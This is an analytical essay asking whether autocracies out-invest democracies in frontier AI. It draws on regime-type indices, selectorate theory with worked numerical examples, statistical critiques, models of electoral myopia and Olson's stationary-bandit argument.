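# Does regime type predict sustained investment in frontier AI development?

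## The claim and what would count as a test

Regime type means how a country chooses and removes its rulers. A democracy is a country whose rulers have to win free elections and leave office when they lose, and any other regime is an autocracy. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades over whether regime type affects a country's willingness to fund projects that take years to produce results, such as railways, basic science and weapons programmes. Frontier AI has revived the argument. The term covers the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the chips and data centres used to build them. Staying at the frontier costs enormous sums every year. The two countries furthest along are the United States, a democracy, and China, an autocracy.

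The autocratic advantage claim is that autocracies invest more, or more steadily, than democracies in technology that takes a long time to pay off. In its strongest form, the argument is that an autocrat faces no election, so he can hold down consumption today to fund something that matures in fifteen years. He can also tell banks, state firms and local governments where to put their capital, and his plans can run for decades because no opposition party will take office and scrap them. A democratic leader, on this view, has none of these powers and has a strong reason to spend on whatever voters will notice before the next election.

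Each step is plausible, but concerns only what an autocrat *can* do. The conclusion also depends on his wanting to do it, and most of the critics challenge the argument on that point.

### Who has argued it, and who disagrees

The best-known precursor of the claim is the Lee thesis, named after Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-time leader. In *Speech by Mr Lee Kuan Yew, Senior Minister of Singapore*, Lee (1992) told a Tokyo audience that economic development has to come first and that democracy may follow. He said that, with a few exceptions, democracy had not brought good government to new developing countries, because their governments had failed to establish the "stability and discipline" that development requires. He was discussing how poor countries catch up, which is different from research at the technological frontier.

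In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen called the Lee thesis, that authoritarian rule helps economic growth, "sporadic empiricism" because its supporters point to Singapore and China and leave out democratic Botswana, which had one of the best growth records in the world. He thought it quite plausible that growth and democracy have no clear relation in either direction. The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen later tested the thesis on more than twenty Asian countries in *Investigating the Lee thesis* (2010). He found that dictatorships invested a larger share of their GDP, but that regime type had no significant average effect on growth.

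In China the claim is close to official doctrine. Xi (2024), the country's leader, told its scientists that one lesson of recent years was that China should make full use of its socialist system's advantage in concentrating resources on major projects. Some Western writers reluctantly agree. An opinion article in The American Mind credits autocracies with structural advantages in AI, including state planning. Computing's *Autocracies...aren’t all bad?*, a column in the British trade press, complains that election winners start by tearing down the losers' work, citing Donald Trump's attacks on the CHIPS Act, the Biden-era programme to rebuild American chip production.

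Zhang (2024) makes a different argument, attributing part of the rapid progress of AI in China and the United Arab Emirates to authoritarian government, which lets companies train models on vast amounts of personal data. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, accept a narrow version of this argument. They find that authoritarian institutions still hurt innovation, other things equal, but may help deep learning research because state surveillance produces large datasets. They leave open which effect is larger.

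Sceptics used to think that autocracies could not do frontier work at all. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) gives their reasons, which were that autocrats spent heavily on jobs and favours for their supporters, officials stole money meant for schools and laboratories, and censorship cut the flow of ideas that innovation depends on. Samuel Huntington's "king's dilemma" was that a ruler could keep tight control and stagnate, or loosen it and risk losing power. The article argues that China escaped this dilemma by combining political control with selective openness, so the sceptics were wrong about China, though not obviously about autocracies in general. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* rejects "speed or democracy" as a false binary, arguing that democracies can reform slow procedures without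 giving up their checks on power.

In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang describes China as an "engineering state" that can concentrate resources on monumental tasks, and the United States as a "lawyerly society". He used to think China was better placed to win in AI over the long run, but he is now less sure. The gap in computing capacity keeps widening, and the heads of Chinese labs remember what the state did to Jack Ma, one of the prominent technology entrepreneurs whom regulators went after from 2020. On this account, the same state power that directs capital also frightens the people who use it well.

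Much of the disagreement comes from treating frontier AI as one kind of thing. Knutsen, writing for the Japan Economic Foundation in 2022, reported that autocracies, all else equal, invest more in industrial infrastructure and industrialise faster, while democracies have a clear edge in generating technological change. Frontier AI involves both building data centres with their own power supplies, which is a lot like building a dam or a steelworks, and developing better training methods, which is technological change.

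### Four claims in one

It helps to break the autocratic advantage claim into four, since people slide from one to another without noticing.

1. Level: autocracies spend more on frontier technology, in total or as a share of the economy.
2. Steadiness: autocracies cut that spending less often and less deeply.
3. Direction: in autocracies the state decides where more of the money goes.
4. Results: autocracies get more for each unit of money.

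Any of these four can hold without the others. The Asian dictatorships Knutsen studied had a high level of investment of all kinds, but not the results. A country's spending can be high on average but unsteady, swinging between boom and collapse. A democracy can invest more in AI than an autocracy does, through its private firms, while its government directs hardly any of the money. Direction is the easiest of the four to establish and the least interesting alone, because a state gains nothing by directing investment unless that makes the investment larger or steadier, or produces better technology.

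Xi himself has distinguished the level of China's research spending from its results. *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, from Tracking People's Daily, translates a later speech in which he reported that research spending grew by an average of 10% a year over the five-year plan that ended in 2025. It reached 2.8% of GDP, exceeding the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, for the first time. In the same passage he complained of wasted research funds and inefficient, duplicated investment, although he has more reason than anyone to promote the system.

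### Measuring regime type

Most current research relies on V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy project. It asks country experts, typically five or more for each item, to score features of a political system such as media censorship or election violence, and combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index measures the quality of elections and the strength of courts, legislatures and civil liberties. The older Polity index runs from −10 to +10, with higher scores for more democratic countries.

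Scores suit statistics, but most arguments use categories. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, sort countries into four:

| Category | Test | Examples in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but not free and fair enough | Russia, Singapore |
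| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections | United States, United Kingdom |
| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and legislatures that restrain the executive | South Korea, Taiwan, Germany |

A two-way classification merges the upper two rows into autocracy and the lower two into democracy. It is easy to use but discards a lot of information. It puts Singapore, the home of the Lee thesis, in the same category as China, although Singapore holds multiparty elections. The cut-off also matters. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies, but 21 countries are so close to the cut-off that the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary.

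The United States is the awkward case. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a plausible range of 0.51 to 0.62, and it dropped from liberal to electoral democracy. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* reports that Polity had already cut the country's score from a perfect +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, below its threshold for a democracy. Polity no longer publishes annual updates because it lacks consistent funding, so it is more useful for studying the past than the present. Because the indices classify the country differently, a study that relies on the United States as its rich, high-spending democracy could reverse its finding by switching index. American democracy scores also fell in the same years that American AI spending soared, so a careless regression would show a spurious autocratic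 advantage.

Autocracies also need to be classified by who rules, which V-Dem's four categories don't do because they are based on elections and rights. In a single-party state such as China or Vietnam, a party organisation controls appointments and can outlive any leader. In a monarchy such as Saudi Arabia, a family holds power and passes it down by inheritance. In a military regime, officers rule. In a personal dictatorship, neither the party, the army nor the ruler's relatives can restrain him. Real regimes can combine these types. North Korea, for example, has a ruling party, a dynasty and a personal ruler.

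Autocracies differ in how many people the ruler must keep satisfied and in what happens to his plans when he dies. A party with regular procedures for replacing its leaders could plausibly sustain a twenty-year programme. There is no such reason to expect this of a personal dictator, whose programme lasts only as long as his interest in it. Knutsen's Japan Economic Foundation article reports that personal and military regimes tend to do worse economically than dominant-party ones, although growth is more volatile in autocracies of every kind than in democracies. If something similar holds for research, an average over all autocracies would hide the difference, and the advantage would come from durable parties rather than from the absence of elections.

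### Measuring the money

No statistical office publishes a figure for national investment in frontier AI, so researchers use the nearest available measures, each imperfect in a different way.

| Measure | What it covers | Why it misses frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| GERD (gross domestic expenditure on research and development) | Research and development in a country, with public and private money | Includes every field, from drugs to cars; leaves out data centres that serve customers |
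| Research intensity | GERD as a percentage of GDP | As for GERD; also moves whenever GDP moves |
| Government research budget (GBARD in OECD statistics) | What governments allot to research and development | Leaves out company money and most indirect help, such as tax breaks |
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips | Includes warehouses and offices; leaves out most researchers' pay; company totals often span many countries |

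Comparing countries also means converting currencies, and purchasing power parity (PPP) converts them by what money buys in each country. Suppose a dollar trades for 7 yuan, but 3.5 yuan buys in China what a dollar buys in America. A laboratory with 700 million yuan then has $100 million at the market rate and $200 million at PPP. PPP is fairer for salaries, since Chinese engineers spend their pay in China, but it overstates by a factor of two what the laboratory can spend on imported chips priced in dollars. Much of a frontier AI budget goes to chips, so PPP comparisons make the Chinese effort look larger than it is. Neither conversion accounts for American export controls, which stop Chinese firms from buying some chips at any price.

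Research figures leave out some of the most relevant investment. According to Wang's Hoover Institution essay, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electrical generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. Data centres need electricity, but power stations are not research and development, and China would have built most of its new ones even without AI.

### Obstacles to a test

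The biggest obstacle to a test is the small number of cases. Two countries dominate frontier AI, and they differ in population, income, language, access to chips and much else besides regime type. With only two observations, no statistical method can separate the effects of these differences. Researchers can get enough cases by looking at all research spending in all countries, but that spending is less closely connected to AI.

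Differences in wealth and size confound comparisons between regimes. Autocracies are on average poorer than democracies, and poor countries have more room for fast growth but less money for laboratories. A raw comparison may therefore show a democratic lead in research that is due to higher income. Size matters too, because only a very large economy can pay for a frontier AI programme, whatever its regime type.

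Secrecy is harder to correct for. Autocracies tend to over-report their growth, according to Knutsen's *Playing the long game*, and any government can hide military research. The resulting error in research intensity could be in either direction. A country that spends 2.5 billion on research out of a true GDP of 100 billion has an intensity of 2.5%, but if it claims a GDP of 110 billion, its reported intensity falls to about 2.3%. Inflating the research figure pushes the ratio back up.

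Government spending is also only part of a nation's spending. The claim is that an autocratic government will keep investing when voters in a democracy would lose patience, but most of the money in American frontier AI comes from companies, whose plans can be cancelled by investors but not by an election. The steadiness of American AI spending therefore depends at least as much on financial markets as on the electoral calendar, and the usual argument for an autocratic advantage largely leaves markets out.

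Finally, people choose their examples after the fact, and some country is always growing fast. Knutsen points out that admirers of authoritarian development cited Hitler's Germany in the 1930s and Stalin's Soviet Union in the 1950s, then South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and now China. He adds that for every success like China there is at least one failure like Zimbabwe or Venezuela.

### What would support the claim, and what would refute it

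If the level claim is true, autocracies should spend a larger share of GDP on research over decades than democracies of similar income and size. Countries that change regime are a better test, because much else about them stays the same. If democratisation shortens a government's time horizon, research spending as a share of GDP should fall some years after the change, or at least grow more slowly than before. South Korea and Taiwan both democratised and continued to develop. A rise in their research share after democratisation would count heavily against the claim.

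Measuring steadiness means recording how often spending fell after inflation, how far it fell, and how long it took to recover. The claim predicts fewer and shallower cuts under autocracy, even in recessions and after a change of leader, when spending plans are hardest to maintain. There is some reason to doubt this, because economic growth varies more in autocracies than in democracies, both between countries and from year to year. Research budgets would have to be an exception to that pattern for the claim to hold.

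Evidence of direction must show that a state's money reaches frontier AI, rather than politically useful firms or the same project in ten provinces. Showing that the state controls a lot of money is not enough. The test of results compares what countries achieve for similar spending. A cheap and capable Chinese model may be weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because Wang attributes part of the Chinese labs' success in staying close to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If the other model is American, American spending covered some of the cost of the result.

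China's record alone could support only a claim about China. One autocracy that failed to sustain investment could not refute a general claim about autocracies, since a tendency can have exceptions. A claim about regime type requires the same pattern in Russia and the Gulf monarchies, after accounting for the effects that oil revenue and small populations would have under any government.

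## Selectorate theory: whom a ruler must satisfy and what gets funded

An autocrat will fund far-off technology only if doing so serves him, and rulers want first to stay in office. Selectorate theory is the best-known attempt to work out which kinds of spending keep them there. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it, most fully in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives a compact version of the model, which describes every political system by two numbers instead of sorting countries into democracies and autocracies.

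In selectorate theory, S is the size of the selectorate, meaning everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. In a democracy that is the electorate, and in a single-party state it is roughly the party's membership. W is the size of the winning coalition, the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. That coalition may be half the voters or a dozen generals.

### How the model works

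The model is a game played in rounds. In each round the leader has a budget R, which she can spend on public and private goods. Public goods, such as national security or the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as monopolies and kickbacks, go only to members of her coalition. If she buys x units of public goods at a price of p each and gives g units of private goods to each of the coalition's W members, she spends px + Wg and keeps the rest.

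A challenger then names his own coalition, which must include at least one of the leader's supporters, and proposes his own mix of goods. The selectorate chooses between him and the leader. The leader loses office only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him.

Giving every supporter one more unit of private goods costs W, the number of supporters the leader needs, so buying loyalty this way becomes more expensive as W grows. One more unit of a public good costs p however many people enjoy it. A leader with a small coalition therefore relies on private goods, and a leader with a large one shifts towards public goods.

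How much she must spend in total depends on loyalty. The challenger can offer to hand out the whole budget in his first round, but nobody can hold him to a promise about later rounds. Once in office he will learn which people he likes and trusts, and he will rebuild his coalition from them. A supporter who defects to him has only a W/S chance of a lasting place. The leader already knows who her friends are, so her supporters expect to keep theirs. In the form that Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, gives the condition, the leader survives as long as

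public + private + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × private ≥ the challenger's best offer

Here "public" and "private" are the values a supporter gets each round from the leader's goods. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a supporter gives to the next round relative to this one. The third term is the value of loyalty, the future private goods a defector would probably lose. When W/S is low, this term is large, so the leader can give supporters less now.

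To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the budget is 1,000, the coalition has 10 members, all spending is on private goods, and δ is 0.5. A challenger who spends the whole budget can offer each member 100. If the selectorate has 1,000 people, a defector has a 1% chance of a lasting place in the challenger's coalition, so the leader can keep her coalition's support by paying each member about 50, which leaves her half the budget. If the selectorate has only 20 people, that chance is 50%, so she has to pay each member about 67 and keeps a third of the budget.

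Leaders prefer a small winning coalition (W) and a large selectorate (S), which in practice means rigged elections in which everyone can vote. In a monarchy both are small, so the few insiders can bargain for more. In a democracy W is often around half of S. A democratic leader spends most of the budget, relies more on public goods, and is the easiest to remove.

The pattern reverses once W passes half of S. If a challenger needs 80 out of 100 selectors, the leader can block him by keeping the support of 21. Her effective coalition is then smaller than under simple majority rule, so she goes back to private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such systems are rare, but the result means that requiring more people to agree need not lead to more public goods.

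The loyalty term also depends on insiders trusting the leader to keep them, and those around Stalin or Mao had little reason to. Zeilberger reworks the model for insiders who are as unsure of their place under the leader as they would be under a challenger. The loyalty term then disappears, and the leader has to spend everything to match the challenger's offer. Zeilberger also identifies a source of policy volatility that exists only in autocracies. This counts against the steadiness claim, although the result is derived algebraically and has no budget data to support it.

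### A research programme under two coalitions

Suppose a research programme costs 20 and is worth 0.5 to every citizen, including the members of the leader's coalition. The leader can fund the programme or divide the 20 among those members.

If the winning coalition has 5 members (W = 5), each would get 4 in private goods, eight times the 0.5 that the programme is worth to them. They prefer the money, and a leader who funds the research anyway could lose their support to a challenger who offers it. If W is 200, each member's share of the money is only 0.1, so they prefer the programme and the leader funds it.

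The coalition's preference switches at 40 members, where 20/W equals 0.5. In general, a coalition prefers the programme when W is greater than the programme's cost divided by its value per person. The number of citizens doesn't affect this threshold. In a country of 10,000 people, the programme would create benefits worth 5,000 at a cost of 20, but a coalition of five would still turn it down.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a similar example, in which $1,000 can either buy a public good worth $20 to each person or be split among the coalition. Members of a coalition of 10 would prefer the split, which gives them $100 each, while members of a coalition of 100 would get only $10 each and would prefer the public good.

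This reasoning implies the opposite of the autocratic advantage claim. An autocrat is free from voters, but he depends on a few people who each lose a large sum whenever he funds something for everybody. The example also understates his difficulty because it assumes that the benefits arrive at once. Any delay would make them worth less to the people he has to satisfy.

### What kind of good is AI research?

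The example assumes that research benefits everyone equally. This is roughly true of openly published science, since one laboratory's use of a new training method doesn't stop another from using it. But governments fund much else under the heading of AI, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues stress that real policies mix public and private benefits. They illustrate this with defence, which gives the whole country security and contractors profits. How much of the money becomes private reward depends on whether the state puts contracts out to public bidding or gives them to cronies regardless of quality and cost overruns.

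Suppose the five insiders own the companies that do the research. Each will accept the programme in place of 4 in cash if at least 17.5 of the 20 comes back to them as profit, because each then gets 3.5 plus the 0.5 that every citizen receives. That leaves 2.5 for actual research, and the calculation optimistically assumes that this would still produce the full benefit. Padding the contracts gets a research budget approved but does little for research, because paying scientists reduces the insiders' profit. The country's recorded research spending would still equal the democracy's.

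Lamberova's *The Puzzling Politics of R&D* cites work by Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti arguing that government research subsidies raised the profits of politically connected firms without changing their efforts to develop new technology.

The prediction reverses for tools of political control, such as the AI that Chinese police forces buy. Suppose the 20 buys a surveillance system that is worth 30 in total to the coalition because it protects their privileges, but every citizen loses 0.2 in privacy and freedom. In a coalition of five, each member gets 6 minus 0.2, or 5.8, which is more than the 4 they would get in cash. In a coalition of 200, each member gets 0.15 minus 0.2, a net loss of 0.05, so they would prefer the 0.1 in cash. Only coalitions with fewer than 50 members would buy the system.

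The reversal depends on the harm to others. Without it, any coalition would pay 20 for something worth 30 to its members. The fact that AI can be a private good therefore doesn't by itself show that autocracies will spend more on it. They have a stronger motive than democracies where the technology helps insiders at other people's expense.

Even a small coalition may fund weapons, because its members can lose more from defeat than ordinary citizens do. Suppose a military AI programme costs 20 and cuts the chance of losing a war by ten percentage points. If defeat would cost an ordinary citizen 5, the programme is worth 0.5 to her. An insider might lose 50, because his position and fortune would go with the regime, so the programme is worth 5 to him. That is more than the 4 in cash he would get if a coalition of five split the 20, so the coalition funds the programme.

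| What the 20 buys | Who gains | Coalition of 5 | Coalition of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research | Everyone equally | Prefers cash | Funds it |
| Research contracts for insiders' firms | Mostly insiders | Funds it if seven-eighths returns as profit | Funds it without any kickback |
| Weapons against a serious threat | Everyone, insiders most | Funds them | Funds them |
| Surveillance | Insiders, at others' expense | Funds it | Prefers cash |

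Total government spending on AI is a poor test of the theory because the answer changes from row to row. If an autocracy outspends its rivals on surveillance, that isn't evidence that it would outspend them on basic research. It may even fear the research. Lamberova cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that rulers sometimes block new technology because it could enrich or empower people outside the elite.

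Large coalitions may also favour open research less strongly than the example suggests. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the theory's core assumptions do not clearly imply that inclusive regimes will provide public goods. That prediction needs extra modelling choices, which they consider unjustified. Leaders of such regimes may be more likely to provide club goods, which a group shares and outsiders can't use. If 20 could buy computing centres worth 0.6 to each of the 200 supporters and nothing to anyone else, the supporters would choose them over open research worth 0.5.

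The model is about government budgets, so it applies only indirectly to private investment in American frontier AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count property rights and the rule of law as public goods, so leaders with large coalitions should provide more of both. Investors who trust the courts can then commit capital for longer. On this view, a democracy could lead in AI investment without its government funding much AI.

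Selectorate theory still allows autocracies one possible advantage in funding AI. A leader with a small coalition and a large selectorate has the most money left after rewarding her supporters, and she can spend it as she likes. If AI fascinates her, she can fund a programme that none of her supporters wants. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that leaders hold this surplus in reserve to reward loyal supporters in a crisis. A programme funded from that reserve could be very large, but it would be among the first things cut in an emergency.

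### Small coalitions that built anyway

The most damaging evidence against the theory comes from East Asia. *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2013) argues that the theory makes every Communist state look like North Korea, with a narrow elite, harsh repression and little for anyone else. In the theory's own data, China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical, unchanging scores for the size of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) through nearly the whole period. Yet China and Vietnam grew fast after their reforms, while North Korea stayed poor. The theory also predicts that the Philippines, with its higher W, would outgrow Taiwan and South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it grew more slowly.

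Gallagher and Hanson trace the failure to two assumptions. The first, in the original model, is that people outside the selectorate can't threaten the ruler except by working less and so paying less tax. Real autocrats fear revolt, and those in Taiwan and South Korea also faced hostile Communist neighbours and had few natural resources to live off, so they invested in schools, infrastructure and export industries while repressing labour. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolution to the model, but they kept the second assumption, which puts political freedoms in the same category as education and other goods that promote growth. The model therefore doesn't allow a ruler to expand these goods while restricting freedoms, which is what China has done.

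Selectorate theory also assumes that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things. Gallagher and Hanson think the composition of a coalition matters at least as much as its size. Under Deng Xiaoping, China's reformers gave more seats on the Communist Party's Central Committee to provincial officials who gained from markets and foreign trade, and the party promoted local officials based largely on growth and foreign investment. The top leadership hardly changed in size. Its main expansion came in 2002, when the Politburo's Standing Committee grew from seven to nine members.

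In the worked example, research gets funded if something makes it worth more than 4 to each of the five insiders. A foreign threat can do that, and so can a coalition whose members run technology ministries or owe their promotions to technology projects. This keeps the model's logic intact but makes it much less predictive, because an observer must now know who the insiders are and what they want.

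It is hard to find out whom an autocrat must satisfy. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of the theory's use on autocracies, questions whether selectorate and winning coalition are useful concepts where formal rules for changing leaders don't exist or don't matter. Even specialists on China disagree about who belongs to its selectorate. Susan Shirk emphasises the Central Committee, but Yang objects that this neglects retired party elders and the army.

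### The statistical dispute

*The Logic of Political Survival* reported that larger coalitions were associated with better results on dozens of measures, including growth, literacy and life expectancy. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) reran 70 of the book's estimates and found that a statistical error had inflated most of them.

The error was in how the book separated the effect of W from that of democracy. Its measure of W has a correlation of 0.8 with democracy scores. An ordinary regression handles this overlap by ignoring the variation the two share and using the cases where they differ. The book instead replaced the democracy score with the part of it that W and S could not predict, which assigned all the shared variation to W. Clarke and Stone proved that the resulting estimate for W has the same bias as an estimate that leaves democracy out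 altogether.

After the correction, 28 of the 70 coefficients were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant with the opposite sign. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. By the book's estimate, the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years of life expectancy compared with the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this estimate was more than four times too high.

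Two of their examples bear on the autocratic advantage claim. In the book, government spending as a share of GDP rose with W, with a coefficient of 2.32. The corrected coefficient, from the same 2,373 observations, was −4.47. For national savings, the estimate fell from 12.64 to −2.58, which is not significantly different from zero, while democracy itself was associated with lower savings. That last result supports the idea that autocrats can hold down consumption, though the savings may fund apartment blocks as easily as laboratories. The correction also strengthened a few of the theory's results, including the one for investment.

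Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied in the same journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the statistical criticism and ran new tests without the faulty method. W had the predicted effect, with statistical significance, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

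The reply shows that the theory doesn't depend on the original mistake, but it doesn't resolve the measurement problem. The book's index of W takes only five values, and its index of S takes only three. When Clarke and Stone tried a different measure of W/S, 10 results significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were insignificant and only 2 supported it. Gallagher and Hanson, who read both sides, stayed sceptical for this reason.

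Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built a better measure from V-Dem data. It generally fitted data on 30 measures of government policy better than eight standard indicators of regime type did, including among autocracies alone. The comparison among autocracies is the most relevant one for ranking them, although two of the theory's inventors made it.

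The two sides disagree about why democracies provide more public goods. If Clarke and Stone are right, the cause is something about democracy other than coalition size (W), and W is little help in predicting which autocracies will fund research. Either explanation is compatible with a broad gap between democracies and autocracies. In a 2009 cross-country study, the economist Robert Deacon found that dictatorships generally provide lower levels of public goods such as schooling, roads, safe water and sanitation.

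*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) extends the comparison to long-term benevolence, a measure based on wider development outcomes. Democracies are at least as likely as autocracies to exceed any given level of this measure. Autocracies' growth rates vary widely, with a few spectacular successes, but their benevolence scores do not show the same pattern.

### A laboratory test, and the missing one on research

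*An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (Bausch, 2014) used a laboratory experiment, in which the experimenter can set the size of the coalition directly and so avoid the confounding in comparisons between countries. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes what appears to be the same experiment, planned for New York University. Leaders of small groups of players decided how to use their group's resources. In the "democracies" a leader needed a majority of votes to win a bonus, and in the "autocracies" she needed only one supporter besides herself.

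Leaders who needed a majority put more into public goods, and their citizens ended up better off on average. Autocratic leaders earned more for themselves. The groups also fought simulated wars. Bausch expected that democracies able to communicate would organize better in these wars and found some evidence that they did, but they didn't win more often.

This laboratory result is good evidence that coalition size by itself can change what a leader spends on. It is weaker evidence about AI investment, because no participant had to decide whether to fund an uncertain project that would take fifteen years to mature.

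The cross-country tests have a similar gap. Clarke and Stone's outcomes range from measles immunization to black markets but don't include research spending. The closest is education spending, where the estimated effect of coalition size shrank by at least half after the correction. Deacon's public goods are also basic services. Anyone who cites these studies as evidence on frontier technology assumes that governments treat laboratories as they treat schools and water pipes.

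Lamberova found no earlier study of politicians' incentives to fund civilian research. She argues that funding it makes them look competent. In her model, only a capable leader can pick good research projects, so voters treat the choice to fund research as a sign of ability, long before any results arrive. In survey experiments in the United States and Russia, people rated politicians who favoured research as more competent than those who put infrastructure or education first. Among OECD countries, governments that raised research funding also had higher approval ratings.

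Leaders in both kinds of regime have this motive, so it gives neither a clear advantage in spending. It may affect results more than spending. The signal is informative only while incompetent leaders don't find it worth imitating, and in Lamberova's model they imitate it when holding office is valuable enough. Selectorate theory implies that office is worth most to leaders with small coalitions, because they keep the most money. If both models are right, autocracies should have more leaders who fund research for appearances and choose the projects badly.

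## Time horizons: elections, tenure and succession

The research programme in the coalition example produced benefits immediately, but real programmes rarely do. A ruler who funds technology that takes ten or fifteen years to mature may be out of office when the benefits arrive. A ruler's time horizon is how far ahead they consider the consequences of a decision. The claim that autocracies have an advantage depends on autocrats having longer time horizons than elected leaders.

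### Why elections might discourage investment

Researchers in public economics, climate politics and the welfare state commonly blame short-sighted policy on voters' biases, as Cronert and Nyman (2026), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, point out. But elections could produce the same result with rational voters. Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, show how, in a model with two periods and an election between them. In the first period

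performance = ability + results of effort − investment + luck

Performance could be income per person. Investment, i, lowers it now and raises it by f(i) in the second period. Voters see only the total, and they re-elect the politician if it is at least what they would expect from someone of average ability. She can therefore look more able by investing less. She invests up to the point where

β f′(i) = 1 + βgc

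The left side is the present value of the return on the last unit invested, with β as the discount factor. On the right, 1 is the unit's cost to society, and βgc is the present value of what the incumbent loses through a lower chance of re-election. Here c is the value she puts on another term, and g is how much one unit of performance changes her chance of winning it. If βgc is 0.5, she turns down a project that costs 1 and returns 1.4 in present value, although society would gain from it.

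Voters expect a politician to underinvest and raise their standard accordingly, so underinvesting doesn't improve her chances of reelection, which stay at one half. She still underinvests because if she invested the efficient amount, she would miss that standard and look incompetent.

In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, the electoral bias against investment shrinks when luck matters more. Among 20 OECD countries between 1975 and 2000, they found that a one-point rise in economic volatility was followed by a budget deficit about 0.35% of GDP lower. That fits the model, but deficits are only a rough guide to how governments treat research. In the model, limiting politicians to one term removes the electoral penalty for investing, but it also weakens their incentive to work hard and stops voters from keeping good leaders.

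This mechanism can operate without elections, but only when the investment is hard to see. An autocrat whose generals would remove him after a bad year has the same reason as an elected leader to cut investment they can't see, and he may value office more than any democratic leader does. In Lamberova's model, by contrast, leaders gain from funding research because voters notice the decision. A national AI programme with a published budget is closer to this model, while training more doctoral students is closer to Bonfiglioli and Gancia's.

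Aidt, Dutta and Loukoianova, in *Policy Myopia*, show that voters' inability to see investment immediately creates a short-term bias only if electoral control is also imperfect or governments cannot commit tax revenue in advance. Aidt and Dutta (2007), in *Policy myopia and economic growth*, trace the bias to the combination of delayed observation, economic growth and binding limits on revenue, and argue that the growth of government eventually leads to it. On these accounts, democracies should differ a good deal in how short-sighted they are.

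The evidence on politicians is mixed. Raveh and Tsur, in *Political myopia, public debt, and economic growth*, argue that the prospect of re-election shortens incumbents' horizons and that economic growth worsens the resulting bias towards deficits. They tested this on American states from 1963 to 2007. If elections drove short-sightedness, it should get worse as an election approaches. But *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (2024), which followed elected politicians for three years, found no evidence that their choices between short-term and long-term policies depended on how close the next election was.

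Voters may also be less impatient than the usual argument assumes. In an experiment, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found little evidence of plain impatience. Citizens discounted delayed policy benefits largely because they doubted that the policy would work or that later governments would continue it. This suggests a democracy could win support for a long programme by making it hard to cancel.

### Olson's stationary bandit

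*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) gives the classic explanation of why a selfish autocrat might invest for the long run. It starts from China in the 1920s, where people apparently preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily, to a roving bandit called White Wolf. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, but a stationary bandit like Feng robs the same people every year, so he leaves them a reason to produce and pays for order and other public goods that increase what he can tax.

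How much an autocrat invests depends on his share of the gains. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he funds public goods until the last dollar spent adds three dollars to that income, because he then gets his dollar back. He would turn down a research project that adds two dollars to national income for each dollar spent. A ruling majority receives a larger share of the gain, because its members earn wages and profits as well as controlling taxes. In one of Olson's examples, the majority receives four-fifths of national income, so it would fund anything that adds more than $1.25 per dollar spent.

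So even a perfectly secure autocrat invests less than such a majority would. But Olson warned against assuming that real democracies behave this way, because small parties and lobbies have narrow interests. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity.

An insecure autocrat is much worse for investment. Olson reasoned that a ruler who expects to lose power soon gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield while he is in power. Suppose a data centre is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects three more years in power would collect 15 by taxing it and 100 by seizing it. Even without discounting future revenue, he would collect more by taxing it only if he expected to rule for more than twenty years.

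A secure ruler can promise not to seize investors' assets, but no court can enforce that promise because he can overrule every judge. Investors also have to consider what his successor might do. They will therefore invest less than the ruler's actual plans would justify.

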